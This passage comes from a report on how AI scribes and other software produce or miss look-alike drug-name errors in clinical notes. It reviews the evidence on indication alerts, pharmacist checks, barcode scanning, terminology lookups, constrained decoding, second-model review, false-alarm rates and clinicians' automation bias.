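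Galanter and colleagues suggest that the alerts work by making prescribers pause and think about the patient. A prescriber who meant to order hydroxyzine can spot the slip during that pause, but one who is copying "hydralazine" from an earlier note may accept a suggested diagnosis of high blood pressure. The software then adds that diagnosis to the problem list, and later orders for hydralazine set off no alert.

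### Choosing a condition along with the drug

Touchdose, a prescribing tool from the Imperial College London spinout Dosium, asks the prescriber for both a drug and an indication. It then takes details such as age and weight from the patient's record and calculates the dose. Bryony Dean Franklin, who has worked on the tool, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that she expects fewer look-alike errors "because it's making you match things up". For example, a doctor who entered hydralazine by mistake should be unable to match it to itching.

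The tool's trial did not test that expectation. Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of an indication-based, patient-specific prescribing tool on prescribing errors*, reviewed orders from a children's emergency department and a children's ward in London. They found errors in 7.1% of 1,567 ordinary orders and 1.2% of 241 orders written with Touchdose. The study compared orders before and after the tool's introduction and was not randomized, so part of the improvement could be explained by other changes or by prescribers' choice of which orders to write with it.

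The two rates also cover prescribing errors in general, including any dose more than 10% outside the recommended range. If wrong-drug errors occur in about one prescription per 1,000, the ordinary orders would contain one or two and the Touchdose orders probably none. A study of this size could not measure a tool's effect on name confusion, even if the tool eliminated it.

An earlier simulation has a similar gap. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, Feather, Clarke and colleagues (2024) asked 24 prescribers to write ten orders each, half of them with the tool, Touchdose. Errors fell from 28.3% of orders to 6.6% with Touchdose, but the error categories were dose, route, frequency, patient, formulation and brand, with none for the wrong drug. Participants also had to enter each finished order in the hospital's software,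 where they could still have picked the wrong name.

### Two kinds of pharmacist check

When an American outpatient pharmacy receives an electronic prescription, staff select the drug again in their own software, and a pharmacist compares their selection with the prescription. *Detecting Potential Medication Selection Errors During Outpatient Pharmacy Processing of Electronic Prescriptions* (Lester, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes this double-check as mostly effective, although a heavy workload still leaves room for mistakes. The check finds errors made in the pharmacy but not errors in the prescription itself, because if a prescriber orders hydralazine by mistake and staff select hydralazine, the two match.

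To catch a wrong prescription, the pharmacist has to judge whether the drug suits the patient. One pharmacist did this by questioning procarbazine for a patient with no history of cancer. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) write in *Performance of large language models in prescription review* that China requires such a review of every prescription before dispensing. They put the daily workload at hundreds to thousands of prescriptions, which leaves little time for each.

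Huang and colleagues tested five language models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, each of which stated the diagnosis. On average, the models found 41% of the drugs that did not fit the diagnosis, ranging from 17% for Qwen to 59% for Kimi and Doubao. The ChatGPT model tested was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old, so these figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The main score also did not count false alarms, which matter when most prescriptions are correct.

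A model may be more useful alongside a pharmacist. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested the two separately and together on 91 planted prescribing errors in 16 specialties. The combination was most accurate, at 61%, and was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone on errors that could cause serious harm.

Pharmacies can also use alerts about confusable names. Dutch pharmacies surveyed in *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* thought such alerts helped to prevent errors. But some of the alerts were wanted by fewer than 70% of respondents, possibly because they concerned commonly prescribed drugs such as oxazepam and hydrochlorothiazide. Showing an alert only when the drug does not fit the patient's diagnosis could reduce the number of alerts, if the pharmacy knows the diagnosis.

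### Barcode scanning

Before giving a medicine in hospital, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the pack, and the software compares both with the electronic order. If the order is for hydroxyzine and the nurse has picked up hydralazine, the software displays a warning.

Galanter and colleagues considered barcoding the only measure supported by strong evidence among those hospitals commonly use against name confusion. No barcode study qualified for the review by Bryan and colleagues. But they accepted only studies that reported results specifically for look-alike, sound-alike errors, and scanning can prevent wrong-drug errors whatever their cause.

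Scanning cannot correct a wrong order. If a doctor orders hydralazine because of a faulty AI note, the scanner accepts hydralazine. If a nurse then realises that the patient needs something for itching and fetches hydroxyzine, the scanner warns against it even though it is the right drug.

### When the model also writes the reason

Checks that use the patient's condition work best when the drug name and the reason for prescribing it come from separate sources. A doctor who picks the wrong drug from a menu does not change the patient's diagnosis. An AI scribe, however, may write both the wrong name and a reason that matches it, such as "hydralazine for high blood pressure".

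How much a matching reason should reassure a reader depends on how often wrong names come with one:

odds of a wrong name after a match = odds before × P(match | wrong name) ÷ P(match | right name)

Suppose one drug name in 1,000 is wrong. A diagnosis from an older problem list might match 95% of the right names but only 10% of the wrong ones. A match would lower the chance of an error to about 1 in 9,500. If the model instead generates a reason to fit whatever name it has written, the reason might match 99% of the right names and 95% of the wrong ones. A match would then lower the chance of an error only to about 1 in 1,040. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, researchers would have to collect wrong drug names from AI notes and examine the reasons beside them.

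A reason in an AI note can still help catch a wrong drug name if it came from the conversation. If the doctor said "for the itching" and the scribe got the reason right but the drug wrong, the note would read "hydralazine for itching", and an alert reader could spot the mismatch. But a reader can't tell from the note alone whether the reason came from the doctor or the model.

The audit by Fox and colleagues shows that scribes fill gaps with specific, unsupported details. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, yet the note recorded an aspirin allergy. The audit also found about 32 cases in which Scribe A left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated. In one, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis behind it.

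An invented reason for a drug can weaken every later check that relies on it. If software copies "high blood pressure" from the draft into the problem list, an order for hydralazine won't set off an indication alert. A tool like Touchdose would accept the order if the scribe filled in both the drug and the indication. A pharmacist would also have less reason to call the doctor. The procarbazine order might have gone through if a scribe had added a cancer diagnosis to the record.

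### Cetraben and cetirizine

Checking a drug name against a correct diagnosis may not reveal that cetirizine has been written in place of Cetraben. Suppose a doctor prescribed Cetraben, a moisturiser, for itchy eczema, but the note lists cetirizine, an antihistamine. Cetirizine does not treat the eczema itself, but doctors sometimes prescribe an antihistamine for the itching, so the note seems reasonable.

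The error could then pass all four controls. An indication alert would not appear if it accepted eczema as a reason for cetirizine, and a doctor asked to choose an indication might select itching. A pharmacist would see a common antihistamine for an itchy patient, and a barcode scan would match the pack to the order.

The instructions might reveal the error, since people apply Cetraben to the skin and swallow cetirizine. "Cetirizine, apply twice a day" should make a pharmacist question the prescription. But a model that adjusts the reason to suit the drug could also change the instructions to "one tablet a day". A pharmacy record would help if the patient had collected Cetraben before, but not if this was the first prescription. The patient might still notice the error on receiving tablets instead of the expected cream.

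### Cues from outside the note

A dependable cue has to come from outside the model's text. The existing problem list qualifies if a person entered the diagnosis, or at least if the diagnosis was there before the consultation. Hospital software would need to record where each diagnosis came from and ignore any that it had copied from the draft under review. However, a condition diagnosed that day would not be on the older list, so a correct new prescription for it would set off an alert. The doctor could prevent this by entering the reason for each new drug before seeing the scribe's version.

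In The Pharmaceutical Journal, Julia Scott suggests software that detects when a doctor is writing about a chest infection but has selected penicillamine. The check would work best if the doctor entered the diagnosis and the AI scribe supplied only the drug, because the comparison would then use two separate sources. If the scribe supplied both, they might share the same mistake.

Giving a scribe access to the patient's record might prevent some errors, but it could also help the model find a plausible reason for a wrong drug. If a patient has both itching and high blood pressure, a model that has wrongly written "hydralazine" for the itching could use the high blood pressure to justify it. Separate software should therefore check the drug against the patient's problem list after the scribe has finished, although in this case it would miss the error because high blood pressure is on the list.

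The pharmacy record is more useful for that patient. If she has collected hydroxyzine every month for two years, a switch to hydralazine warrants a phone call. This cue is strongest the first time the pharmacy supplies the wrong drug, because after that its record contains hydralazine too.

Patients can also catch errors. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports several cases in which patients noticed mistakes in AI-written records that a professional had missed. The accounts came from 44 people who chose to share their experiences, so they do not show how often patients find errors. One patient who found a wrong diagnosis in a summary was also a health professional. Someone without medical training might not realise that "cetirizine" is the wrong name for a cream.

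The doctor can make the error easier to spot by reading each new medicine aloud from the draft, with its form and purpose, before the patient leaves. A patient who has just heard about a moisturiser then has a clear reason to object to "cetirizine, a tablet for the itching".

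## Checking AI output against its source and against lists of real terms

A patient or pharmacist can object to a wrong name only after someone has shown it to them. Software can check a draft before the doctor opens it, and it does not depend on anyone noticing that a name looks odd. Each kind of check works on some near-miss terms and not on others:

| Check | Blends | Substitutions | Invented names |
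|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology lookup | Catches them if it searches for whole phrases | Misses them | Catches them |
| Source matching | Often misses them if it uses a list of real terms | Catches most if the transcript is right | Often misses them if it uses a list of real terms |
| Restricting the model to listed terms | Prevents them | Can cause them | Prevents them |
| Transcript correction | Can repair them | Can repair or cause them | Can repair them or turn them into substitutions |
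| Review by a second model | Catches some | Catches some if the transcript is right | Catches some |
| Flagging names with close neighbours | Catches many | Catches many, along with a great many correct names | Catches many |

### Looking up whole terms

A terminology lookup has four steps:

1. Find the clinical terms in the draft.
2. Put each one into a standard form, for example by expanding abbreviations.
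3. Search a terminology for the whole term.
4. Flag any term that is not there.

The first step, finding the terms, is hard for a simple program that only searches the text for entries in the terminology. In "old left basilar ganglia infarct", it would find "infarct" but skip "basilar ganglia", which isn't an entry. To catch the blend, another program has to mark "basilar ganglia" as the name of a body part before the lookup begins.

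In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026), Challa, Zhou and colleagues used SNOMED CT to screen cancer records that language models had written as training material for other software. Of 512 records, a format check rejected 148 and the SNOMED CT check rejected another 24. Those 24 rejections are not a count of made-up terms, because the check measured how well a record's wording matched the terminology, and a record with one blend among many real terms could pass.

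A lookup also flags correct terms that are missing from its list, such as newly approved drugs and foreign brands. RxNorm covers the American market, so a search of it could well reject Cetraben, a British brand, but accept cetirizine written in its place by mistake.

Abbreviations are difficult because they are short and often have several meanings. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for the SNOMED CT codes for terms in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of their codes did not exist in the American edition. The phrases the models handled worst were mostly abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. Some of the missing codes were out of date, and others belonged to versions of SNOMED CT that the British health service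 or an American hospital company maintains for its own use.

A lookup easily catches a nonexistent code. Every SNOMED CT code also ends in a check digit, which software calculates from the other digits, and nearly all the malformed codes failed that test. Drug names have no built-in check, so only a list of real names can show that "dimicillin" is not a drug name.

However, most of the wrong codes were real. In one version of the test, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 exactly which phrases to code. About 14% of its codes did not exist, 45% were right, and the remaining 41% or so were real codes for the wrong concept. Looking up whether each code exists would have caught only about a quarter of the errors.

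The true accuracy may be higher. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and that system supplied many of the reference answers, so some codes marked wrong may differ from those answers only in detail. The test also excluded drugs, and the models were older than the best ones of late 2026.

A lookup can catch some substitutions if it compares more than the name. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes MEDIC, a system that drafts the instructions on a prescription label. It extracts details such as the verb and the form of the drug, and compares them with the pharmacy's catalogue. If the extracted verb is "apply" but the catalogue lists a tablet that patients "take", MEDIC makes no suggestion. The same rule would block "cetirizine, apply twice a day", but not hydralazine written for hydroxyzine, because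 both come as tablets.

### Comparing the draft with its source

Checking output against its source can catch a wrong drug name even when the name is real and the instructions fit it. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes such a check, built for the drug company GSK, which receives reports of suspected side effects in many languages. The team trained a language model to translate Japanese reports into English. Drug safety experts reviewed 210 of the translations and found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in 127.

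The check, called MISMATCH, works as follows:

1. Search the Japanese report and the English translation for every name in GSK's drug dictionary.
2. Treat a brand name and its generic name as the same drug.
3. List the drugs that appear in only one of the two texts.
4. If there are any, hold the translation back for correction or human review.

Hakim and colleagues tested the check on 20 of the 210 translations, chosen at random. It flagged every drug name that the reviewers said the model had made up. This is encouraging, but 20 translations are too few to show that the check never fails. If they contained ten made-up names, a check that catches 80% of such names would still have about an 11% chance of catching all ten.

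MISMATCH missed some misspelled drug names when the translation also spelled the same name correctly elsewhere. The correct spelling matched the Japanese report, and the misspelling was not in the dictionary, so the check found nothing unmatched.

An AI scribe could produce a more dangerous version of this error. Suppose a patient takes hydroxyzine and mentions that hydralazine made her dizzy years ago. If the draft lists hydralazine as a current medicine, checking only whether the name appears in the transcript would miss the error. Software also has to compare the details given about the drug in the draft and the transcript, such as whether the patient takes it now.

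A clinical note also differs from a translation because it is a summary, so a good note may leave out a drug that the patient mentioned in passing. To avoid false alarms, a supplier might therefore ignore drugs that appear only in the transcript. The comparison could then miss an invented name. If the doctor said "penicillin" and the model wrote "dimicillin", a search for dictionary names would find no drug in the note to compare. A terminology lookup would catch this error, so a scribe needs both checks.

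Source matching also requires a text source. Med-Gemini wrote "basilar ganglia" in its report on a CT scan, so there was no transcript to check the report against.

The most serious limit of this check for AI scribes is that a note passes if it faithfully copies a wrong transcript. A supplier could catch errors that only one speech recogniser makes by running a second on the same recording and comparing the transcripts. But both might be biased towards the more common of two similar names, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had each heard the patient.

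### Restricting the model to listed terms

A supplier can also stop a model from writing unlisted terms in the first place. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), which concerns computer code, describes the usual method, called constrained decoding. Before the model adds each token, separate software tests every possible next token against a set of rules. It sets the probability of any forbidden token to zero, and the model chooses from the rest:

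new probability of a token = its old probability ÷ total old probability of all permitted tokens

If a model can only write drug names that appear on a list, it cannot write "dimicillin". A list of anatomical terms would likewise prevent "basilar ganglia", unless the list contained that error.

Restricting a model to a list of real names can cause errors when the right name is not on the list. Suppose a model has written "cet" and gives "raben" a probability of 0.90, "irizine" 0.06 and "uximab" 0.01, with the other 0.03 going to pieces that complete no real name. Without the restriction, it will probably write Cetraben. If the list lacks Cetraben, only cetirizine and cetuximab, a cancer drug, remain, and the probability of cetirizine rises to 0.06 ÷ 0.07, or 0.86. The restriction makes an unlikely error the most likely output, and the wrong name is correctly spelled.

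A misspelling in the transcript can have the same result. If the recogniser writes "dimicillin" for an unclear word, an unrestricted model may copy it, and the reader can see from the strange spelling that something is wrong. A restricted model has to write a real drug name, perhaps penicillin, so the reader no longer has that clue.

Born and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. In one version of their test, software retrieved the five SNOMED CT concepts closest in meaning to each phrase, and the model had to choose one. Nonexistent codes almost disappeared, with one from each of the two Claude models and none from GPT-5.2. But the share of correct codes fell from around 70% to between 16% and 20%, probably because the right concept was often missing from the five. The researchers did not try to optimise the retrieval step, so a better search would presumably make the drop smaller.

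Some systems rely on instructions instead. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) describes a prompt that tells the model to look up each code with a search tool and never make one up. A model may not follow its prompt, so software should still check that the returned code was in the search results.

Restrictions also do little to make a note as a whole more accurate. In *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026), a test of software that writes notes directly from audio, they mainly improved the form of the output. A safer design for drug names would always allow one extra answer, "not on the list", followed by the words exactly as the recogniser transcribed them. The model could then keep Cetraben, and the doctor would see that the name needed checking.

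### Correcting the transcript

Because source matching cannot detect a wrong transcript, some researchers try to correct the transcript before the model uses it. *MedSpeak* (Song, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a network of related terms to help it make these corrections. Some links in the network describe medical relations, such as one condition being due to another. Others connect words that sound alike, such as hypoplasia (underdevelopment) and hyperplasia (overgrowth). The researchers found the sound-alikes by combining edit distance with a program that converts spelling into approximate pronunciation.

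For example, a recogniser might write "chorioamnionitis" (an infection of the membranes around a fetus) instead of "chorioretinitis" (an inflammation at the back of the eye). The model can find the alternative through the sound link, and the medical links help it choose the condition that fits the rest of the case.

Song and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions that a computer voice read aloud. Training the model on such questions cut the word error rate from 7.72% in the raw transcripts to 3.58%, and adding the network lowered it to 2.99%, so most of the improvement came from the training. They did not report a separate result for drug names.

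Two features of the test made it easier than a consultation. The model's input included the written answer options, which could contain the correct spelling of a misheard term. Its training data may also have included some of the test questions, because the training questions came from the same three collections. Given perfect transcripts, the model answered 56.3% of the questions correctly before training and 92.5% after, a suspiciously large gain.

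*MedAstra* compares its own method with MedSpeak's on its set of easily confused terms:

| Method | Terms identified correctly | Rare terms recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 71.6% | 58.9% |
| MedSpeak correction | 82.4% | 71.6% |
| MedAstra | 89.6% | 81.9% |

These figures look like strong support for correction, but the method described in the paper could not have produced MedAstra's gain at its default settings. The corrector scores each possible replacement for a word:

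score = 0.55 × sound + 0.35 ÷ (1 + edits) + 0.10 × meaning

The sound value is 1 if both words have the same Soundex code and 0 otherwise. The code represents a word's first letter and the next few consonants. The meaning value depends on a separate list of related terms. The corrector replaces a word only if the score is above 0.75.

Cycloserine and cyclosporine have the same Soundex code and are two edits apart, so without a link in meaning they score 0.55 + 0.35 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Even two words with the same code that are one edit apart score only 0.725. The corrector can therefore suggest alternatives but never substitute one unless someone supplies the list of related terms. *MedAstra* notes this problem and acknowledges that records of the test set and the original runs are missing, so the table is best treated as a reason to run a better-documented test.

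Correcting a finished transcript works with any recogniser, including a commercial one that the hospital cannot alter. But *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to improve recognisers, rates the robustness of this approach as low to medium. It gives a high rating to fusion, which combines the recogniser with a separate language model during transcription. One likely reason is that a corrector with only the text cannot check the audio.

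*A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) warns that models meant to remove errors may add new ones. A correction model biased toward familiar drug names could change a correct "penicillamine" to "penicillin". If it overwrote the transcript, checking the note against that transcript would miss the error. A supplier should keep the original transcript and mark every change, so that the software and the doctor can compare the original with the corrected version.

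### Review by a second model

A second language model can check the draft against the transcript for disagreements. Unlike a dictionary search, it can compare the statements about a drug in the two texts. For example, it could flag a note that lists hydralazine as current when, according to the transcript, the patient stopped taking it years ago.

The evidence for this kind of review is fairly good for statements in general. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Fox and colleagues' own panel of AI reviewers counted errors after the fact, so their audit does not show how well such a panel would work as a safeguard in a clinic.

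Adding a model from another company may help less than expected. In that audit, the full panel, which included a second model and a tiebreaker, produced a result only one percentage point different from that of the stricter model alone. The instruction given to the reviewer mattered far more, so a hospital has to test the exact prompt it will use.

A second model may also share the first one's weaknesses. If both infer a drug's class from its ending, both may accept "dimicillin" as a penicillin. Without the recording, the second model can spot a misheard name only if the named drug does not suit the patient.

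The review would be easier to verify if the reviewer only had to copy, for each drug in the note, the sentence from the transcript that supports it. Ordinary software could then confirm that the sentence is in the transcript and contains the drug's name. A missing or altered sentence would be a clear reason to flag the drug, and a doctor could check it quickly.

### How many flags are false alarms

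An agreement rate of 93.2% leaves disagreement on 6.8% of statements. If a third of those disagreements were false alarms and drug names behaved like other statements, the checker would wrongly flag about 2.3% of names. Wrong names are so rare that, even at that rate, false alarms could easily outnumber them.

The following figures are invented to show the scale. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 drug names are wrong, and that a check catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990:

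false alarms = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

share of flags that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 200) ≈ 4.3%

If consultations mention five drugs on average, the 10,000 names come from 2,000 consultations. A doctor with 20 patients a day would see about two flags a day, but a real error only about once every 11 working days. Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching the tenth error:

| Correct names wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share that are real |
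|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,004 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 209 | 4.3% |
| 0.5% | 59 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 47% |

The first row shows roughly what could happen if software flagged every name that closely resembles another. Karet found that similar names are common, so flags based on similarity alone would appear beside a large share of correct names. Limiting the flags to published lists of confused pairs would reduce their number but miss many real mix-ups, including most of the pairs in the Chicago alert study.

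A terminology lookup should raise fewer false alarms with use. If it flags Cetraben, a hospital can add the name to the list, and the lookup will not flag it again. Flags for names that closely resemble other names do not decline in this way, because hydralazine will always resemble hydroxyzine.

When a term has a close neighbour, software could instead run a second check that the doctor does not see. If hydralazine appears in a transcript, the recogniser could compare how well that part of the recording fits hydralazine and hydroxyzine, ignoring how common each drug is. It would flag the word only if hydroxyzine fitted as well or better. This would address the recogniser's bias towards common words, but its value would depend on how different the two names sound in a noisy room.

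A second model could also screen the flags from another check. If it kept 8 of the 9 real ones in the example and dismissed 95% of the 200 false ones, the doctor would see 18 flags, of which 44% would be real, but one more error would be missed. This assumes that the second model does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first check.

### Showing that a name is uncertain

Software can also show the doctor which names are in doubt, for example by highlighting the most uncertain words in the model's output. Hakim and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when one token has most of the probability. Their display coloured the most uncertain 10% of tokens, with stronger colours for the top 5% and 1%.

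The model's uncertainty tended to be higher for translations that the experts judged clinically accurate than for inaccurate ones, and higher for translations without drug errors than for those with them. A doctor who checked only the coloured words could therefore miss the worst errors.

For an AI scribe, the speech recogniser's uncertainty is likely to be more useful than the language model's. Suppose the recogniser gives hydralazine a probability of 0.52 and hydroxyzine 0.45. If it passes on only the word "hydralazine", the language model can copy the name with near certainty, and its probabilities won't show that the recogniser was unsure. To preserve that information, the supplier would have to pass both candidates and their probabilities to the software that displays the note.

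Those probabilities are useful only if they match how often the names are correct. When the recogniser gives names a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten should be right. A supplier can test this by grouping drug names by probability and checking each group against accurate human transcripts of the recordings. Rare names need a separate test, because good results for common drugs could hide poor results for the names most at risk.

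When the doubt is large, the scribe could leave the name blank and link the gap to the recording. The draft might read "started [medicine name unclear] for itching", and clicking on the gap would play the few seconds in which the doctor named the drug. The doctor might accept a highlighted "hydralazine" even if it was wrong, but a blank has to be filled in, which the doctor can often do from memory. The surrounding words should stay as close to the conversation as possible, since an invented reason for the prescription could mislead the doctor.

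Doctors take time to fill in blanks, so a scribe cannot leave one for every name that closely resembles another. If it left 2% of names blank and consultations mentioned five drugs each, a doctor would fill in about one name every ten consultations. That might be acceptable for new prescriptions and allergies, where an error can do the most harm.

A later reader may take an empty allergy field to mean that the patient has no allergies. The software should therefore display "allergy reported, name unclear" and prevent the doctor from signing until someone has entered the name or confirmed that it is unknown. The supplier has to keep the recording at least until then.

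## What clinicians notice when they review AI text

A clinician still has to read and sign the draft, whatever checks the software makes. Clinicians catch many errors this way, especially those that turn a sentence into nonsense. Near-miss terms are harder to see. For example, it took fifteen months for the press to report "basilar ganglia".

### Why a wrong term can look right

A reader can spot some errors without knowing anything about the patient. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe a Dutch-language AI scribe that wrote "plantenzorg" (plant care) instead of pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid. It also turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported no fun.

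A near-miss term is less jarring because readers recognise a word partly from what they expect to see. "Hydralazine" begins like "hydroxyzine", has the same number of letters and belongs in a list of medicines, so the reader has no reason to stop.

People can also read a wrong name correctly and still not notice that it is wrong. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. People miss the mistake because both men are Old Testament figures. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, found a similar effect with names that sound alike, such as in a question about Louis Armstrong setting foot on the moon. Hydralazine resembles hydroxyzine in both ways, since the names sound similar and both are medicines.

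Even people who are looking for errors miss many of them. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), two annotators marked the errors in 33 notes. Together they found 329, but only 171 were marked by both. Most of the other 158 were minor slips in ordinary words, but 32 involved clinical information.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects other published results. In one test, two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained an error, without seeing a source document. One judged 81% of the texts correctly and the other 69%, including texts with no error. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that could be inferred from the rest of the report. They caught 62% on average, but individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%, so a hospital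 cannot assume its doctors review equally well.

### Dictated notes before and after review

Zhou and colleagues also measured what review achieved before AI scribes. They followed 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with an accurate transcript of the recording:

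| | Raw transcript | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Errors in drug names or doses | 186 | 15 | 6 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 | 32 | 17 |

Transcriptionists cut medication errors by 92%, leaving 15, and the doctors' review removed nine of those. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, credits human review with cutting the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcriptionists made most of that reduction, bringing the share down to 14.7% before the doctors' review. A hospital that uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the doctor has to find the errors that the two used to find between them.

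One raw transcript listed verapamil, a heart drug, instead of Rapamune, which prevents organ transplant rejection. Both names contain "rapam". The transcriptionist seems to have caught that error, but in another raw transcript "groin mass" became "grown mass" and stayed that way in the signed note. Like "basilar ganglia", "grown mass" combines real words and is easy for a reader to miss.

Doctors in the study signed a note a median of 23 hours and 25 minutes after getting it back, by which time they may have forgotten what they had dictated. Sixteen signed notes still contained the question marks that transcriptionists use for words they cannot make out, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Because doctors can sign a note with an obvious blank in it, software that leaves a doubtful drug name blank also has to block the signature.

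### How much of an AI draft doctors change

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on a pilot run at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes, and the supplier provided editing figures for 960 of them. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

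Doctors may have read a note carefully even if they did not edit it. They assessed 356 drafts in detail and had no concerns about 68% of them, so they could have left 15% of notes unedited because nothing needed changing. But 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor rated as a serious risk if left uncorrected. At that rate, about eight of the 143 unedited notes would have contained one. The true number could be lower, because doctors normally correct serious errors they see, or higher, because the 5.3% includes only errors they noticed. The researchers did not compare signed notes with recordings, so the number of errors that remained is unknown.

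Surveys have the same limitation. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. A doctor who overlooks most errors would report a low error rate, making the scribe seem better than it is.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

If researchers plant the errors themselves, they know exactly what a reviewer has missed. Biro and colleagues did this with 20 primary care doctors, who reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained serious errors:

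- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

When doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient portal messages, at least 65% missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor corrected all four faulty drafts, yet 90% said they trusted the drafts.

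These figures also show that doctors can edit a draft without catching its error. At least 13 doctors missed each error, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have changed something else and left the error in place. A hospital that tracks the share of words its doctors change would count those four as active reviewers.

The typo is the most relevant error for near-miss terms. At most seven of the 20 doctors corrected it, even though a misspelling should be easier to spot than a correctly spelled name for the wrong drug. Some of the others may have noticed it and judged it harmless. Neither summary gives the misspelled name, so it is unclear whether the typo produced the name of another real drug. With only 20 participants, a miss rate of 65% is consistent with a true rate from about 43% to 82%.

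Reviewing these messages differs from reviewing a scribe's note because the doctors had no recent conversation with the patients to remember. On the other hand, more than one in five drafts contained an error, and wrong drug names are probably far rarer than that in a scribe's notes.

Rare errors are easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in images that resembled baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a note is a different task, but doctors probably also grow less watchful when draft after draft is correct.

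### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warned about it in its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, quoted in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026).

A randomised trial in Pakistan suggests that doctors trained in AI use can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. These averages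 cover all six cases, so the gap on the three faulty ones was probably about twice as large.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with a simulated AI system for rating mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists received correct suggestions for the first ten mammograms, then wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. According to the review, the fluency of language models could plausibly make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

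These experiments concern judgements, where a doctor can be unsure and reasonably give some weight to another opinion. Whether the patient said "hydroxyzine" is a matter of fact, and a doctor who remembers it clearly has no reason to defer to the scribe. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and a drug name gets harder to verify as the doctor's memory of the conversation fades.

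### What double checks achieve

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check high-risk medicines. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows that answer and only confirms it.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses almost always made the required double checks, but rarely made them independently. Checks that weren't independent, called primed checks, did not reduce errors or their severity compared with a check by one nurse, according to IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*. Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that errors were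 rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to. They may have paid more attention to checks they chose to make.
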